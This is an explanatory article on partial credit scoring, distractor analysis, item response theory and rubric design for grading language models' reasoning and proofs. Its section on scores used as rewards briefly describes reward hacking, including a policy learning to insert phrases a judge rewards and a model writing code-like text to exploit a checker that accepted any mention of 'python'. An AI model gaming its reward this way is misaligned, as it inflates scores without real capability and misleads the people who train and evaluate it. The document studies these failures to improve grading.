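# Partial credit scoring and distractor analysis for grading AI reasoning

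## What partial credit and distractor analysis measure

Partial credit scoring gives partly correct work a mark between zero and full marks. Distractor analysis is the study of which wrong options people choose on a multiple-choice test, and why. Both come from psychometrics, the field that builds and checks tests of knowledge and ability. They matter for AI because developers test language models on exam-like questions and train models on the resulting scores. In both cases, a right-or-wrong mark on the final answer can misrepresent the reasoning behind it.

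Take a short problem. A coat costs £240. A shop cuts the price by 20 per cent, then cuts the reduced price by a further 25 per cent. What does the coat cost now? The first cut brings the price to £192, a quarter of £192 is £48, and so the answer is £144. Four responses to it might look like this:

| Response | Working | Final price | Right/wrong mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% off £240 is £192; 25% off £192 is £144 | £144 | 1 |
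| Slip | 20% off £240 is £192; 25% of £192 is £48; 192 − 48 = 154 | £154 | 0 |
| Lucky | The cuts overlap by their difference, 25 − 20 = 5 points, so the total cut is 45 − 5 = 40% | £144 | 1 |
| Additive | 20% and 25% make 45% off | £132 | 0 |

The rule in the lucky response is false. The two cuts overlap by 20 per cent of 25 per cent, or 5 per cent, which happens to equal the difference between 25 and 20. On a £100 coat with cuts of 10 and 30 per cent, the same rule gives £80, but the true price is £63.

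Right/wrong scoring gives the sound response and the lucky one the same mark, although the respondent who got lucky will probably fail the next discount problem and the one who reasoned soundly will probably solve it. It also gives the slip and the additive response the same mark, although the first respondent only needs to subtract more carefully and the second misunderstands percentages.

### Two ways to recover the lost information

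The coat problem is an item, meaning one question or task on a test. The person or language model that answers it is a respondent. The answer counted as correct, £144, is the key. In a multiple-choice version, wrong options such as £154 and £132 would be distractors.

One remedy is to score the work in steps, using a rubric (a written scoring guide). Here the rubric could have three criteria worth a point each: the price after the first cut is £192, the second cut applies to £192 and not to £240, and the final price is £144. The sound response would earn 3 points, the slip 2, the lucky response 1 and the additive response 0. To award those points, a person or a judge (a language model that grades answers) has to read the working. The order of the scores also depends on the rubric's author, who could reasonably give no points for a right price with no valid step behind it.

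The other remedy is to record which wrong answer the respondent gave. Anyone who adds the percentages will get £132, and the same person will get £60 for the £100 coat with cuts of 10 and 30 per cent. A misconception is a stable false idea that produces predictable wrong answers like these across different items. An answer of £154 is much less useful for predicting the next answer, since the respondent may not repeat the slip. Recording wrong answers is easy because it requires no working, but a single £132 only suggests a misconception. It also doesn't identify respondents who reach the correct answer by luck. Step scores are limited too, because two respondents can lose the same number of points for quite different faults.

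Language models' wrong answers can contain a good deal of correct work. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on engineering problems generated from 150 templates, each of which also computes every intermediate quantity in a reference solution. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46 to 59 per cent of those quantities, while coincidental matches would account for at most 17.5 per cent. Domain experts then read 137 wrong answers from four models. Calculation errors were the most common fault for each model, and conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones.

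It is harder to tell how often models are right for bad reasons. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 per cent of the correct answers from three models, but these were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and are now old. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models. In the engineering problems, an automatic check flagged a miscalculated step in 0.6 to 23.2 per cent of a model's correct answers, but it catches bad arithmetic, and the lucky response contains none. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules behind correct answers, their automatic checks flagged none of them, and the four judges they tried labelled at most about a third as errors. Low counts of lucky answers in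 strong models may therefore partly reflect how hard such answers are to detect.

### Reliability, validity and the use of a score

Any scoring method should be reliable and valid. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from chance or a grader's whims. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

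Grading reasoning instead of answers can improve validity but reduce reliability. A program that compares the final price with £144 gives the same response the same mark every time, so the grading adds no inconsistency. Its mark is decent evidence that a respondent can produce the right price, but weak evidence that the respondent understands successive discounts. The three-point rubric measures understanding better, but two graders may disagree about whether a muddled sentence applies the second cut to the right amount, and then some of the variation in scores comes from the graders.

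Validity also depends on how a score is used, as Harris writes of educational measurement, so evidence for one use does not automatically carry over to another. Scores for language models are mainly used in evaluation, to compare models or estimate what one model can do, and as rewards, which a training procedure uses to change a model. The same rubric and judge can serve both purposes, but they may work well for evaluation and badly as a reward.

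### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest summary of an evaluation is the percentage of items a model gets right. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this treats all questions equally, whether nearly every model passes them or they sharply separate one model from another. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models, avoids this by estimating the probability of each response from the respondent's ability and the item's properties.

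The oldest model in common use is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, writes the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\exp(\theta - b)}{1 + \exp(\theta - b)}$$

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The probability depends only on the difference between them. An item's difficulty is defined as the ability at which this probability is one half. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so an ability of 0 does not mean no ability.

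The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination parameter, *a*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\exp[a(\theta - b)]}{1 + \exp[a(\theta - b)]}$$

Discrimination is how sharply an item separates respondents of higher and lower ability. Suppose the coat problem has difficulty 0, and two language models with abilities of 1 and −1 attempt it. When *a* = 1, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, and the stronger model succeeds with probability 0.73 and the weaker with probability 0.27. When *a* = 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. When *a* = 0.5, they are 0.62 and 0.38, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of which model gave it.

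The extra parameter appears to be useful on AI benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct. Discrimination varies roughly tenfold between items within every benchmark, and statistical tests reject the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. Estimating so many parameters is still a problem, because a benchmark usually has many items and few models to test.

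The word "ability" can also suggest more than θ measures, since two models with the same θ may be good at different things. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) calls θ overall model performance, which implies less, and adds a term to account for items that systematically favour particular models.

Both formulas use right/wrong marks. If a sound response and a lucky one get the same mark, no estimate of θ can separate them. Psychometricians addressed this limitation with models that record more than right or wrong. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, sorted free responses into ordered categories by how far each got towards a solution. She also estimated ability from the whole pattern of item scores instead of the total; ten right/wrong items allow 1,024 patterns but only 11 totals. As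 Penfield explains, R. Darrell Bock's 1972 nominal response model can keep every distractor separate, whereas ordinary scoring groups them all as "incorrect". Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended Rasch's approach to ordered scores and let the number of score levels vary between items. Samejima's and Masters's models suit work scored in steps, and Bock's suits a record of which wrong option each respondent chose.

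### When the score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try, scoring the attempts, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy (the model being trained) writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker or judge scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*). Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Suppose the four coat responses form one group. Right/wrong marks give the sound and lucky responses +1 each and the slip and additive responses −1 each. Training therefore strengthens the lucky response's false rule as much as the correct method, and discourages the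 slip, a correct method with one subtraction error, as much as the additive misconception. The rubric scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give +1.34 to the sound response, +0.45 to the slip, −0.45 to the lucky response and −1.34 to the additive one.

Those numbers support partial credit, assuming the grader applies the rubric correctly. In an evaluation, an occasional undeserved point does limited damage, because it doesn't change the models and hardly affects their ranking if it falls on all of them about equally. In training, an undeserved point changes the policy. The behaviour that earned it becomes more common and earns the point again. If a judge awards the second criterion to any response that mentions the reduced price, the policy can learn to put that phrase in every answer, whether or not its calculation is correct. Raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure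 is called reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore says that a reward need not be perfect, only reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that whether the policy can find and repeat a grading error matters more than how often the error occurs. When Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the reward during arithmetic training, moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. But a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" drove true performance to nearly zero, because the model began writing code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output.

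Naturally occurring errors can be milder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on tests that accept some wrong programs and compared it with the same model trained on a much larger set of tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out problems. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over the 400 training steps, and untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

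## Writing a scoring guide for reasoning

A rubric writer first has to choose what the score should measure. For instance, giving the lucky response a point in the coat problem makes sense only if the score measures whether responses produce correct prices.

This choice is hard to avoid with mathematical proofs, because many proof problems have no final answer to check, and where there is one, a respondent can find it without proving anything. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried only functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and called it the unique solution. The answer is right, but o3 did not rule out any other kind of function, so its solution would earn few or no points in a competition. The International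 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and similar contests score each proof from 0 to 7, and most research on grading language models' proofs has adopted that scale.

A proof score can measure how much of the argument a respondent established or whether it proved the theorem, and the two measures can rank systems differently. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 51 published results in applied mathematics. A judge graded the parts of each proof to give a score out of 100, and separately decided whether the proof was complete. QED, a system of several cooperating agents, averaged 62.2, and a model prompted to check its own work averaged 60.9. But QED completed 9 of the proofs, while the self-checking model completed 14. The self-checking model is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs complete proofs, even though its average score was lower.

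### Levels or a checklist

With ordered levels, the grader reads the whole answer and picks the description that fits best. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) has a description for every score from 0 to 7. An answer that scores 2 makes a small but worthwhile contribution, such as an easy special case. A 4 has the central insight but is missing significant work, and a 5 has one small but real flaw. These descriptions fit any problem, but the grader has to decide what counts as "significant" in each one.

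With a checklist, the grader judges each criterion separately and adds up the points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a 2025 US olympiad problem that gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. The separate points show where a proof went wrong, which a single level does not.

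Adding up points can reward pieces that never become a proof. Caps help limit this. In the olympiad rubric, for example, a proof with a flawed final lemma cannot score above 5. Miao and colleagues built a similar limit into their checklists, which contain 331 checkpoints of three claims each. The judge grades every claim from 0 to 4, but a claim that depends on a badly supported earlier one (graded below 3) can get no more than 2. Even with this limit, a system that half-proves everything gets the same 50 out of 100 as one that fully proves half the checkpoints by weight, so they also report the share of the checklist that each system proved in full.

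Human olympiad rubrics often mix checklists and levels. Ma and colleagues reproduce one that gives 7 points for a complete proof, takes off 1 or 2 for limited flaws, and gives 1 or 2 for certain partial results, which can't be added together. These are levels, but their descriptions are written for one problem. This seems the better default for proofs, since the parts of a proof are worth little unless they connect. A checklist suits tasks like the coat problem, where each step means something by itself.

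### How many levels

Luong and colleagues' benchmark of 60 proof problems, IMO-ProofBench, has four main levels:

| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | Complete and rigorous |
| Almost | 6 | Sound, with minor errors |
| Partial | 1 | Mostly wrong, with some relevant results |
| Incorrect | 0 | Wrong or irrelevant |

The gap between 1 and 6 reflects olympiad marking, where most solutions get 5 to 7 points because they are essentially correct, or 0 to 2 because the problem remains unsolved. The points are therefore not equal units of progress. Fixing a slip can move a proof from 6 to 7, but it needs its whole central argument to get from 1 to 6.

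Human experts on IMO-ProofBench may give any whole number from 0 to 7, but the automatic judge must choose one of the four values, which causes some error even when it chooses correctly. In a related test of grading, Luong and colleagues count human scores of 4 to 6 as "almost" and 1 to 3 as "partial", then convert a judge's "almost" to 6 and its "partial" to 1. If the human score was 4, a judge that correctly answers "almost" is still 2 points out. A judge that always chose the right label would have an average error of 3.9 per cent.

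More levels are only useful if graders can tell them apart. Mahdavi and colleagues used four levels for their own set of 90 proofs because they expected human graders to be slower and less consistent on the full 0 to 7 scale. They add that the choice between 6 and 7 can be a matter of taste. Ma and colleagues kept all eight scores but grouped them into four bands (0, 1–3, 4–6 and 7). When two experts differed by more than a point, they had to agree on the band.

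A scale can also have too few levels. Ma and colleagues had judges pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the proofs picked by a simple right/wrong judge an average of 2.48 points. The proofs picked by ProofGrader, their 0-to-7 judge, averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that always picking the best proof would have earned. A right/wrong judge cannot rank two proofs that it marks wrong. But the finer scale doesn't explain the whole difference, because ProofGrader also had a rubric and a reference solution, and 0-to-7 judges without them did significantly worse.

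### Rubrics written by a model

Writing a rubric for every problem takes expert time, so Ma and colleagues had a language model do it. Their dataset has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 proofs by three models from 2025. The rubric-writing model received each problem with its official solutions. On the advice of Evan Chen, who writes olympiad rubrics, it had to list what earns points, what earns nothing and what loses points. At least 4 of the 7 points had to go to the main idea.

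Two experts rated the generated rubrics from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). They first compared rubrics by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 18 problems and preferred Gemini's. They then compared prompts with and without examples of human-written rubrics on 36 problems. The examples did not help. One expert preferred the rubrics written without them by 13 to 10 and the other by 17 to 8, with ties on the rest. Both experts gave a 2 or 3 to 35 of 36 rubrics from this round. They judged about 85 per cent of the rubrics in the final dataset to be reasonable and of high quality.

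The rubrics also made judges more accurate. This table gives the average distance, in points, between three judges' scores and the experts':

| Given to the judge | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.11 |
| Plus official solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| Plus rubric | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Plus both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.34 |

ProofGrader gives o3 both documents and takes the median score of five runs, which lowers the error to 0.93. Without the documents, o3 overscored proofs that the experts had scored 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points.

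These figures somewhat overstate how much the rubrics help, because the experts scored with the same rubrics. o3's error was 0.96 with the experts' rubric, 1.16 with a new rubric written by the same model with the same prompt, and 1.33 with only the official solution. About half of the rubric's benefit therefore came from using the same one as the experts.

The experts complained mainly that many rubrics gave credit for stating a lemma, definition or formula without a proof or any sign of why it mattered. They also found that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, Chen's own rubric gave points for the strength of the bound the contestant had proved, by any method, while the generated rubrics gave points for steps in the official solution. Under the published prompt, a problem with several legitimate approaches should get parallel sets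 of checkpoints, and the grader uses the set that gives the highest score. But a model that has seen only one solution must still generate the other approaches itself.

### One problem under two rubrics

A small problem shows how much these faults matter. *What is the largest number of integers you can choose from 1 to 20 so that none divides another? Prove your answer.*

The answer is 10. The numbers 11 to 20 work, because doubling any of them gives more than 20. To show that 11 numbers are too many, the official solution halves each number until it is odd, and groups the numbers that reach the same odd number. For example, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 form one group, and 3, 6 and 12 form another. This makes ten groups, one for each odd number up to 19. In any group the smaller of two numbers divides the larger, so a valid choice has at most one number from each group.

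Answer A gives 10 and the numbers 11 to 20, with the reason. It includes two true facts but uses neither. The first is that if eleven objects go into ten boxes, at least two must share a box, and the second is that every positive integer is a power of 2 times an odd number. Its next step is the assertion that larger numbers are the best choice because they have fewer multiples.

Answer B pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 6, 5 with 10, 7 with 14 and 9 with 18. A valid choice includes at most one number from each pair, and ten other numbers remain, so it has at most 15 numbers. B then wrongly gives 15 as the answer.

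The bad rubric follows the official solution and pays for statements:

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the answer is 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the numbers 11 to 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States the fact about boxes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States the fact about powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Forms the ten groups and draws the conclusion | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **0** |

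The better one pays for what the respondent proved:

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives ten numbers that work, with a reason | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proves an upper limit by any method: 6 points for a limit of 10, 3 for 11 or 12, 2 for 13 to 15 | up to 6 | 0 | 2 |
| States the answer, or a general fact it does not use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **1** | **2** |

The ranking of the two answers reverses. Both scores are now low, as they should be when neither respondent has solved the problem. B loses no further points for its wrong final answer because it has already missed the points for the stronger limit.

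A complete proof by another method scores even lower under the bad rubric. The proof starts with any valid choice of numbers and, if the smallest is 10 or less, replaces it with its double. The double doesn't divide any of the other numbers, because the original would have divided them too. None of the others divides the double, because they are all larger than the original, and the double has no divisor between the original and itself. The choice is therefore still valid and the same size. Repeating this step moves every number into the range 11 to 20, so the original choice had at most ten numbers. With the numbers 11 to 20 as its example, this proof earns 7 points under the better rubric and 2 under the bad one.

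### Dividing the points between steps

Some problems have no natural series of weaker results, so the author has to divide the points among steps. Mahdavi and colleagues tested several ways to do this, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the rubrics and grade the answers. Their system, RefGrader, collects correct solutions from an online forum, groups them by approach and finds the group closest to the answer it is grading. It then splits a solution from that group into two to five main steps and divides 7 points among them.

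One version rates each step from 1 to 5 for how hard it is to think of, and allocates points in proportion. In the number problem, most points would go to the idea of grouping by odd number. Another version allocates points by milestones, meaning intermediate statements that the respondent proves in the official form or an equivalent one. The table gives the average distance from human scores, in points out of 7, on proofs for two 2025 olympiads and on proofs for problems from past IMO shortlists:

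| Method | 2025 olympiads | IMO shortlists |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric or reference solution | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference solution only | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Plain rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Points by difficulty | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Points by milestone | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Difficulty and milestones combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Having a rubric matters much more than how it divides the points. Scoring by difficulty and scoring by milestones performed too similarly to rank, and the plain rubric's instructions already asked for more points for harder steps. Combining difficulty and milestones did worse than using either alone. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that they conflict because difficulty is rated for the steps of one particular solution, while a respondent can reach a milestone by another route. Milestones also look safer for grading language models, because the difficulty ratings describe what a human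 contestant would struggle to think of, and a model may struggle with different steps.

### Other methods, unproved claims and wrong answers

A rubric should say in advance how to score an answer that takes an unexpected approach. Ma and colleagues tell the judge to match each step of a valid alternative proof to the checkpoint that serves the same logical purpose, and not to deduct points for omitting a step that the new method does not need. This flexibility requires a capable judge. With these instructions, o3 had an error of 0.96, against 1.10 when told to follow the rubric strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the strict version (1.23 against 1.34), because it offset the model's tendency to grade generously.

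Incomplete alternative solutions are harder to score. One model on IMO-ProofBench solved a geometry problem by a new method but left a necessary condition out of its key lemma. The human grader saw that the condition was easy to supply and gave 6 points, while the automatic judge marked the whole solution wrong. RefGrader's rules are also strict, giving no points for an alternative main step unless the respondent develops it fully, even if the insight is correct. This stops bluffing from earning points, but it also means that half-finished work earns more points if it follows the official solution. Miao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by judging completeness separately, since a valid proof can pass that check without using the checklist's intermediate claims.

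The safest rule is to give a claim credit only if the answer justifies it. A respondent may use a well-known theorem without proving it, provided they apply it correctly and it is not what they were asked to prove. Under IMO-ProofBench's instructions, a proof with unjustified claims also cannot receive 6 points, the "almost correct" level, so a confident sketch does not qualify.

A response with a wrong final answer cannot get full marks, but under Ma and colleagues' instructions it keeps the credit for justified intermediate reasoning. A response should not lose marks for a wrong start that the respondent later abandons, and IMO-ProofBench's instructions include this rule explicitly. Language models often begin badly, restart and finish with a correct proof. ProofGrader sometimes gave such proofs close to zero because it counted the abandoned errors.

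It also sometimes penalized one mistake twice, first by withholding checkpoints and then by applying a deduction. Miao and colleagues do not allow a further deduction for a gap that has already lowered a claim's grade.

### Open research questions

Open questions have no official solution to divide into steps. For six of them, mostly in optimization, Miao and colleagues replaced the checklist with a single score from 0 to 7 for how far a submission advances the original question. Scores of 1 or 2 are for limited correct observations, 3 or 4 for a substantial partial result, and 5 or 6 for a proof of the core result with repairable gaps. The researchers wrote each rubric from the question and its background, without using the submissions, and stated which outcomes would count as a full answer.

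One question is whether computers on a changing network can solve a certain problem with one update per round, as fast as methods that exchange messages repeatedly. An algorithm that does this, or a proof that the extra messages are unavoidable, would earn 7 points. Two simpler workflows only reproduced a known result and got 2. PACE, the team's research system, got 6 for an essentially complete answer with unresolved details in how the algorithm starts and reports its output.

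Rubrics like these depend heavily on the grader's judgement, yet a judge and human reviewers gave the same score to 13 of the 18 submissions and differed by one point on the other five. But six questions are a small sample, and the team that built PACE also wrote the rubrics.

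## Fitting a partial credit model to the scores

A rubric gives each answer a score, such as 2 out of 3 for the slip in the coat problem. Adding up these scores across a benchmark treats every point as equal, although some points are much harder to earn than others. The partial credit model (PCM), which Masters published in 1982, estimates how hard each point is on the same scale as the respondents' abilities. The results also help show whether the score levels work as the rubric's author intended.

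The PCM treats the whole coat answer as one item with four possible scores, which avoids a problem with treating the rubric's three criteria as separate right/wrong items. IRT models assume that, among respondents of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. The three criteria would violate this assumption, because a respondent who gets the first price wrong will usually get the final price wrong too. Penfield includes groups of dependent right/wrong items among the uses of models like the PCM.

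### How the model works

The PCM applies the Rasch formula to neighbouring scores. Among respondents who score either *k* − 1 or *k* on an item, the probability of the higher score is

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)+P(k)} = \frac{\exp(\theta-\delta_k)}{1+\exp(\theta-\delta_k)}$$

Here δₖ (delta) is the item's threshold for score *k*. When ability equals the threshold, the fraction is one half, so the two scores are equally likely.

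Rearranging the formula gives P(*k*) = P(*k* − 1) × exp(θ − δₖ). Each score's probability is therefore the previous one multiplied by a new term, and starting from a score of 0 gives

$$P(k) \propto \exp\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\theta-\delta_j)$$

For a score of 0 the sum is 0. Dividing by the total for all the scores makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the coat problem has thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5, and a language model with an ability of 0.5 attempts it:

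| Score | Sum of (θ − δ) | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 |

The exponentials add up to 15.59, and each probability is its exponential divided by that total. The expected score is 1.76.

Ability enters the sum only as *k* times θ, so two respondents who take the same items and get the same total also get the same estimated ability, regardless of which items they earned the points on. This makes the PCM simple to use, but it loses the information that Samejima hoped to get from the pattern of scores.

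Each threshold in the partial credit model (PCM) compares respondents who finish with two adjacent scores, though it is easy to misread as the difficulty of a step. Masters's example was the square root of (9.0/0.3 − 5), with a point each for reaching 30, 25 and 5. He described the third threshold as governing whether someone who has already reached level 2 will complete the third step. Tutz (2019) says in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* that this describes a different model, the sequential model, in which a respondent attempts each step only after completing the one before. The thresholds of the two models mean the same thing for the last point, but not for the earlier ones. The first PCM threshold compares respondents who finish with 0 and those who finish with exactly 1, and ignores everyone who went on to 2 or 3, so it does not measure how hard it is to divide 9.0 by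 0.3.

### Choosing between the PCM and its relatives

The generalized partial credit model, which Muraki published in 1992, multiplies every (θ − δ) by a discrimination parameter, *a*, for the item. Neighbouring scores are still equally likely at the thresholds, but the probabilities change faster around them when *a* is larger. In the coat example, the probability of a score of 2 is 0.36 when *a* is 0.5, 0.47 when *a* is 1, and 0.66 when *a* is 2.

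Samejima's graded response model starts from a different idea. Each attempt has an underlying quality, equal to the respondent's ability plus random noise, and the thresholds divide this continuous quality into scores. The probability of scoring at least *k* is

$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \frac{\exp[a(\theta-b_k)]}{1+\exp[a(\theta-b_k)]}$$

The probability of scoring exactly *k* is the probability of scoring at least *k* minus the probability of scoring at least *k* + 1. Since this difference can't be negative, the thresholds *b* must be in ascending order. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the model to judges, with θ as the quality of the work being graded and each wording of the judge's prompt as an item.

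The same three thresholds mean different things in different models. For an ability of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, they give these probabilities:

| Score | PCM | Graded response | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| **Expected score** | **1.76** | **1.71** | **1.46** |

An evaluator should therefore never estimate thresholds with one model and use them in another.

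The sequential model fits tasks in which nobody can earn a later point without the earlier ones. The coat rubric doesn't meet that condition, because the lucky response earned only the point for the final price. The PCM doesn't require points to be earned in order. *Rasch Analysis of the Norwegian Version of the Occupational Balance Questionnaire* gives three situations for using it: some answers are more correct than others, the item divides into component tasks, or graders rate the quality of a performance.

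The graded response model also suits rated quality, especially when a grader reads a whole proof and places it on a single scale. If the evaluator later merges levels, as Ma and colleagues did when they grouped scores of 0 to 7 into four bands, they can drop the thresholds between the merged levels and leave the others unchanged. With the PCM, they would have to fit the model again, because every probability depends on every threshold.

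The choice of model often depends on the amount of data. Penfield recommends models without a discrimination parameter when there are fewer than about 400 respondents, and reports stable PCM estimates from about 300, which is still more language models than most benchmarks have tested. The rating scale model, a PCM in which the gaps between thresholds are the same for every item, needs only about 200 or fewer. Its assumption is plausible for a questionnaire whose items all run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but less so for proofs, where the work that separates a 2 from a 3 varies from problem to problem. Linacre, in *Partial Credit model*, suggests using the PCM over the rating scale model only if the items' curves differ enough to justify the extra complexity and reliability is noticeably higher.

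### Unused and indistinct levels

If nobody gets a particular score on an item, the PCM has no finite estimate for the threshold leading up to that score, because the fit keeps improving as the threshold rises. The usual remedy is to leave the unused score out of the fit and renumber the others.

An empty level doesn't also have to be removed from the rubric, because which levels stay empty seems to depend partly on chance and on that year's problems. ELMO, a small mathematical olympiad, scores each of its six problems from 0 to 7. In ELMO (2026), 37 contestants received 222 scores, none of which was a 4 or 5. In ELMO (2025), 17 of 264 scores were 4s or 5s and none was a 6, a score that graders gave eight times in 2026.

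A level can also be used regularly without separating stronger respondents from weaker ones. The simplest check, and the first on Linacre's list, is whether respondents' average ability rises with their score. If models that get 3 points are no stronger on average than those that get 2, the extra point is not measuring ability.

Raters can struggle to tell score levels apart even when each level has a detailed description. *Evaluating the PANSS using item response theory in forensic psychiatric samples* examines a scale on which trained raters use such descriptions to score the severity of psychiatric symptoms. On one part of the scale, all but one item had thresholds out of order, and many thresholds were very close together. The study concludes that the raters found the levels too similar. Rubrics for proofs also rely on written descriptions, so their levels could be hard to tell apart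 too.

### Thresholds out of order

Suppose an item has scores of 0, 1 and 2, with a first threshold of 1 and a second of −1. At ability θ, the probabilities of the three scores are proportional to 1, exp(θ − 1) and exp(2θ). A score of 1 is more likely than 0 only if θ is above 1, and more likely than 2 only if θ is below −1. No ability satisfies both conditions, so the middle score is never the most likely. Its probability peaks at θ = 0, where it is 0.16, against 0.42 for each of the other scores. If the thresholds were in increasing order, at −1 and 1, the peak would be 0.58.

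Psychometricians disagree about whether thresholds that come out of order mean that the scale is faulty. David Andrich argues that they do, using the example of essays graded Fail, Pass or Distinction. He imagines two judges working independently, one deciding whether each essay deserves at least a Pass and the other whether it deserves a Distinction. A Distinction should be harder to reach, so if its threshold comes out lower, the grades are not working as intended. The PCM doesn't force the thresholds into order, so Andrich treats their order as a test that the data can fail.

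Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, reply that reversed thresholds are not necessarily a problem. When the data fit the PCM, the scores are in order whether or not the thresholds are. Reversal depends on how many respondents get each score, and typically appears when few get a middle one. Tutz also rejects Andrich's argument, on the grounds that the two independent judges are a thought experiment and the PCM does not require one threshold to be higher than another. The scores are in order because, for any two neighbouring scores, greater ability always makes the higher one more likely relative to the lower one.

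A study of a personality questionnaire, *Validity of personality measurement in adults with anxiety disorders*, gives figures that illustrate the dispute. These are the results for its conscientiousness items:

| Answer | Times chosen | Average trait level | Threshold from previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 624 | −0.95 | – |
| Disagree | 1,438 | −0.50 | −1.59 |
| Neutral | 672 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
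| Agree | 918 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Strongly agree | 580 | 0.94 | 1.22 |

The thresholds on either side of "neutral" are reversed, and the study concludes that the middle of the scale malfunctioned. But the average trait level still rises with every answer, including "neutral", which fewer people chose than the answers on either side. On the questionnaire's neuroticism items, the averages were also out of order, which is a much stronger sign of a fault because higher answers did not consistently go with more of the trait.

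Adams, Wu and Wilson seem to be right about the mathematics, but a reversal is still a good reason to look at a level more closely. In olympiad marking, a reversal may simply result from the scale's design. Few solutions get 3 or 4 points, so the thresholds around those scores could easily be reversed even with perfect graders. An evaluator who finds a reversal should check the average abilities and read some answers at that level before changing the rubric.

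The common response to disordered thresholds is to merge levels. In *Measuring Coping in Parents of Children with Disabilities*, parents rated how helpful different ways of coping were, and "moderately helpful" was never the most likely answer. The researchers combined it with "minimally helpful", which put the remaining thresholds in order. That order is weak evidence that the new scale is better, since they merged the levels to produce it. *Method of successive dichotomizations* takes a third position, that disordered thresholds point to a fault in the statistical model, not the data, and that merging levels until the thresholds look right only hides the problem.

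### How many marks an item should carry

*Partial Credit Models*, a chapter of online course notes, argues that an item's maximum score should depend on its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong respondents from weak ones. An item with a higher maximum has more influence on the total, so the extra marks should go to items that discriminate well. Test writers often give harder items more marks, but hard items don't always discriminate well. On a very hard multiple-choice item, for instance, many of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

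Under the PCM, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a right/wrong item by *e* (about 2.7) if the item is worth 1 point, and by *e*⁵ (about 148) if it is worth 5. Making the item worth 5 points therefore has the same effect as fixing its discrimination at 5, whether or not the data support that value.

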